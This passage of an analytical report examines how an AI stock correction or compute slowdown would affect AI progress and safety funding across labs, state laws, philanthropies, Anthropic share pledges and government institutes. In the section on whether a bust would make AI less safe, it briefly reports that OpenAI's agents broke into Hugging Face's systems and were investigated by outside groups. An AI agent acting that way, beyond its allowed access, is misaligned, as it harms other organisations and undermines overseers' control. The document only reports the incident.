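The second assumption comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and better algorithms come only from experiments that use compute. As ideas get harder to find, the growth of algorithmic efficiency settles at

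(*λ*/*β*) × the growth rate of experimental compute,

where *λ* measures how much extra compute speeds up research and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. If laboratories divide their chips between training and experiments in fixed proportions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the amount of training varies. A single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence. The test shows that more training compute helps when algorithms stay the same, but it leaves open the main question of whether algorithms would stop improving without more chips.

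Recent progress fits their model poorly. They used time horizons that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR, which measures them, reported in November 2026 that the horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Compute growth had not sped up to match. Installed compute grew more slowly in the latest year than it had on average since 2022, and OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year, according to Josh You. Much of the acceleration must therefore come from something other than the supply of chips, most likely better algorithms and AI's growing role in research.

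However, some improvements may work only with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Improvements of this kind sometimes gave no benefit in small experiments, or even did harm, so a laboratory with too few chips might discard a good idea after a small test.

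The same work offers DeepSeek-V3 as a counterexample. Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, but the model's final training run took only 2.788 million chip-hours, equal to about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that dependence on scale would hold back progress made through software alone, but expects the effect to be small. AI companies probably measure their algorithms' gains every few months, so little of the measured gain would come from scaling up between measurements. Davidson is guessing at how the companies measure these gains and asks them to publish the data.

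The true effect probably lies between the table's two columns, and the recent acceleration suggests it is closer to the column where algorithms don't depend on chips. In that case, a year of flat chip sales would slow AI progress by perhaps a fifth. Two years of halved sales could slow it by a third or more, as research projects began to compete for the same chips.

### How long the slowdown might last

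A cut in chip sales can delay the growth of AI computing power by more than the length of the cut. Suppose sales halve, stay at that level for a year, and then go back to doubling every nine months. Installed compute eventually runs 21 months behind the old trend: 12 months for the year without growth and nine for the doubling needed to undo the halving. If sales instead return to their pre-cut level after the year and then resume growing, the delay is 12 months. The delay fades only if sales return all the way to the old trend.

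Past construction booms give some reason to expect a slow recovery. American railroad construction took ten years to pass its 1871 peak, and in 2004 telecom spending was still well below its boom level. The AI build-out also faces higher interest rates and local limits on data centers, and a fall in share prices alone would not remove either.

Compute growth may slow even without a correction. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, the slowdown delayed AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can complete them 80 percent of the time by seven years. AI has since progressed faster, so the projected dates are now too late. The delays were long because a lower growth rate compounds every year, so a correction that permanently slowed growth would delay AI progress more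 than a deep cut followed by a full recovery.

A slowdown might be brief because the hyperscalers would survive it. They can pay for a lot of construction from their own income, and they could buy failed competitors' buildings and power connections for less than new ones would cost. Chip production can also expand quickly when buyers return, whereas railroad companies in the 1870s had no comparable way to catch up. Broadcom, for example, doubled its output of computing power in a single quarter.

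Even if spending on chips fell by 62 percent and never recovered, better chips would gradually raise the amount of computing power sold. If a dollar continued to buy 30 percent more computing power each year, annual sales of computing power would halve in the first year and return to today's level about two and a half years later. They would still be far below where they would have been if the boom had continued.

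## What a correction would do to safety budgets

Laboratories, philanthropic funders and governments spend money on making AI systems safe. A fall in AI share prices would affect some of these safety budgets within months and others hardly at all, depending on where the money comes from.

### Safety teams inside laboratories

No leading laboratory publishes its total safety spending, but the laboratories together probably spend more than philanthropists do. If Anthropic devoted 1 percent of its current computing and infrastructure spending to safety research, that would be about $400 million a year, as much as the largest philanthropic funder gave in 2025.

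Laboratories pay for safety work with money from customers and investors, and they still need both, as Primack (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for its IPO*. A fall in revenue alone would not make a safety team unaffordable. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It could lose half of its current revenue and still take in seven times what it did in 2025. But it has since taken on huge infrastructure commitments, and a company can cut research staff more easily than get out of a long lease.

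Managers who are short of cash tend to protect work that brings in sales. Some safety work brings in sales, because businesses won't pay for a model that leaks their data. Research into whether future systems might deceive their developers earns nothing for years. In 2023, OpenAI promised a team doing this research a fifth of its computing power, but it disbanded the team within a year, while the boom was still under way.

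AI companies might also look for steadier customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that they could turn to military work to survive a bust. Their safety staff might then keep their jobs but spend more time on the tests a defense ministry wants.

### What the law would protect

Three American states have passed laws that would limit the cuts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison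 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A laboratory therefore has to keep enough people to write the framework, notice incidents and answer the auditors' questions. OpenAI's revenue would have to fall by 99 percent before New York's main duties stopped applying to it. But none of the three laws sets a minimum for spending on safety research, and a laboratory could comply with all of them after closing its long-term research teams. It could also weaken its framework to save money, though California would require it to publish the change and the reasons for it. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a research team.

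### Philanthropic funders

Independent safety groups rely heavily on a few funders. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
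| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Others | 62 | 238 | Various |
| **Total** | 566 | 1,852 | |

The totals are somewhat too high because some funders give to others on the list. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. Even so, giving has probably about tripled in a year, and Coefficient's share has fallen from 72 to 54 percent.

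Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, depends on AI share prices more than its founders' history suggests. Meta, Facebook's parent company, is one of the hyperscalers, so an AI bust would probably reduce the value of any Meta shares the founding couple still hold. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, but moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

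The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed because nearly all its wealth is in one company. The $250 million figure for 2026 is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI, but by November it had not published a list of them.

### Money tied to Anthropic's shares

The largest potential source has barely begun to pay out. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) describes three pools of Anthropic shares meant for charity:

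- **The company's Public Benefit Fund** holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each. The board may add more if the share price rises far enough, so the fund would grow faster than the price in a boom.
- **Employees** have pledged about $23 billion in shares. Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion, since it gives up to three shares for each one pledged.
- **The seven founders** have promised 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price. They can legally change their minds.

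The first two pools were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and would be worth $136 billion at the $83 offer price. Anthropic's shares fell below that price on their fourth day of trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). A 58 percent fall from the offer price, the median in past build-out busts, would reduce the pools' value to about $57 billion.

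That is still 30 times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, but most of it may go to other causes, and the recipients have not been chosen. A bust would therefore reduce the money that safety groups hope to receive, but would not affect most of their present budgets. Groups already hiring in expectation of that money would suffer most.

Many of these donors can't sell before a bust. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but most must wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away the rest. The founders may have to wait until November for much of theirs. The value of the founders' pledge can change a lot in that time. It rose from nearly $80 billion in October 2026 (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) to $112 billion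 a month later.

### Government institutes

A bust would also reduce the tax revenue that funds government safety institutes. American income tax receipts fell by about a fifth between 2000 and 2003, partly because Congress cut tax rates. But safety institutes cost so little that their budgets probably depend more on politicians' interest in AI than on total revenue. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025.

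Some public programs also use company money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million for outside research. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. These contributions would be easier to cut than a government department.

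### How a fall in shares reaches grants

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, keeps 60 percent of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent a year. If those shares fall 58 percent and nothing else changes, their value drops from $6 billion to $2.52 billion. The fund is then worth $6.52 billion, and its annual grants fall from $500 million to $326 million. The percentage cut in grants is the share of the fund in AI multiplied by the fall in AI shares, or 0.60 × 0.58, which is about 35 percent.

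Many foundations base their grants on the fund's average value over several years, which delays the cut. The next table assumes the fund stays at $6.52 billion after the fall. For simplicity, it ignores the effect of the grants on the fund's value.

| Year after the fall | No averaging ($ million) | Three-year average ($ million) | Five-year average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 326 | 442 | 465 |
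| Second | 326 | 384 | 430 |
| Third | 326 | 326 | 396 |
| Fourth | 326 | 326 | 361 |
| Fifth | 326 | 326 | 326 |

Basing grants on the fund's average value over three years gives grantees an extra $174 million over the first two years. To do this, the foundation spends 6.8 percent of its reduced fund in the first year instead of 5 percent. Averaging works well if prices recover soon. In past booms, though, shares took a median of 26 months to reach their low, by which time a three-year average would have passed most of the cut on to grantees.

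The foundation's other investments could also do worse than in the example. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd (2024) points out that other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, and that donors could lose half their capital. If the foundation's other $4 billion fell by 20 percent, grants would drop to $286 million.

### What happened after 2000

The dot-com bust barely reduced foundation grants overall. American foundations' assets fell by about 10 percent between 2000 and 2002, but they still gave around $30 billion a year from 2001 to 2003. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation did much worse because it held mostly shares in Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off. Its assets fell from about $13 billion to less than $5 billion, and it cut its yearly grants by more than half.

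American companies' total spending on research and development fell by only a few percent in 2002. But Lucent, the telephone equipment maker whose Bell Labs had invented the transistor, cut its own from about $3.5 billion in 2001 to $1.5 billion in 2003.

AI safety's biggest funders and employers depend on the same industry, so its budgets have more in common with those of Packard and Lucent than with those of the average foundation or company.

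### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one large funder in a bust. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support projects on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

On November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. People who had left other jobs to start projects lost the money they were counting on. Some groups also had to return money they had received, because FTX's bankruptcy managers could reclaim payments made before the collapse. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several such projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

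Open Philanthropy invited applications within weeks from grantees who had lost their funding, but paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks and raised its standards. It had lost money too, because Meta's shares had fallen by about three-quarters from their 2021 peak. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Other funders only partly filled the gap, according to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*.

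By 2025 Coefficient alone was giving far more each year than the Future Fund had ever committed, so replacing the lost money took about two to three years. Meta's shares had risen more than sixfold from their 2022 low, which made this easier. The AI boom helped cause that rise, so safety groups could not count on a similar one after an AI bust.

An AI bust would probably be less sudden than the loss of FTX. Falling prices wouldn't let anyone reclaim past grants, and a foundation that has lost half its assets can still pay something. But many safety groups have now built their budgets around Coefficient, while the Future Fund was less than a year old when it failed. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026.

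### Would a bust make AI less safe?

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36.6 million from Coefficient. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for such work just when it was most needed. The work would be most needed then if laboratories responded to a shortage of cash by taking more risks.

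A bust could also help safety work. A year of flat chip sales might slow AI progress by an estimated fifth (see the previous section), which would give safety researchers more time. Safety groups could hire skilled people leaving struggling AI companies and rent chips for less. Government institutes might find it easier to keep staff, which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says they have struggled to do.

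Suppose grants fall by 35 percent, but salaries and chip rents fall by 20 percent. Safety groups could then do 0.65 / 0.80 = 81 percent as much work as before. If AI progress also slowed to 80 percent of its normal speed, they would do about as much safety work for each step of progress as now. If grants fell by the same amount but only costs fell or only progress slowed, they would do about a fifth less for each step. This calculation is rough, because the 20 percent fall in costs is a guess and safety teams inside laboratories are left out.

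People concerned about AI safety disagree about the political effects of a crash. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that it would weaken AI labs' resistance to restrictions and turn journalists and the public against them. Todd expects nearly the reverse. He thinks safety advocates would look like alarmists who fell for a bubble, and politicians would lose their sense of urgency.

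Earlier busts led to new laws, such as the 1935 law against stacked electricity holding companies and the stricter accounting rules that Congress passed in July 2002, after WorldCom's fraud. But those laws mainly addressed financial abuses. After an AI bust, Congress would probably find it easier to regulate data center debt than to restrict dangerous models.

### What funders have done to diversify

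Safety groups now have more funders, though some of the new money comes from the same people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group. But Moskovitz supplied $29 million of that fund's main 2026 round. Tallinn supplied the other $34 million, and he was an early investor in Anthropic.

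Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates its funding. Its donors may still own AI shares, since ordinary index funds hold them. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million for AI safety over three to seven years, which would help grantees through a slump if he can keep paying.

Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies as well as making grants. In October 2026 it said that by default it gives the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies affected by its policy work. Giving the shares away does not make the fortune that funds its grants any less exposed to a correction.

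Some donors have a reason to keep their AI shares. Todd describes "mission hedging", holding investments that do well when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and donors have more to spend on safety. If it stalls, they have less, but the need is also smaller. The hedge works only if share prices rise and fall with the danger. AI shares could fall because of debt or interest rates while the models kept improving, much as telecom shares fell while internet traffic grew.
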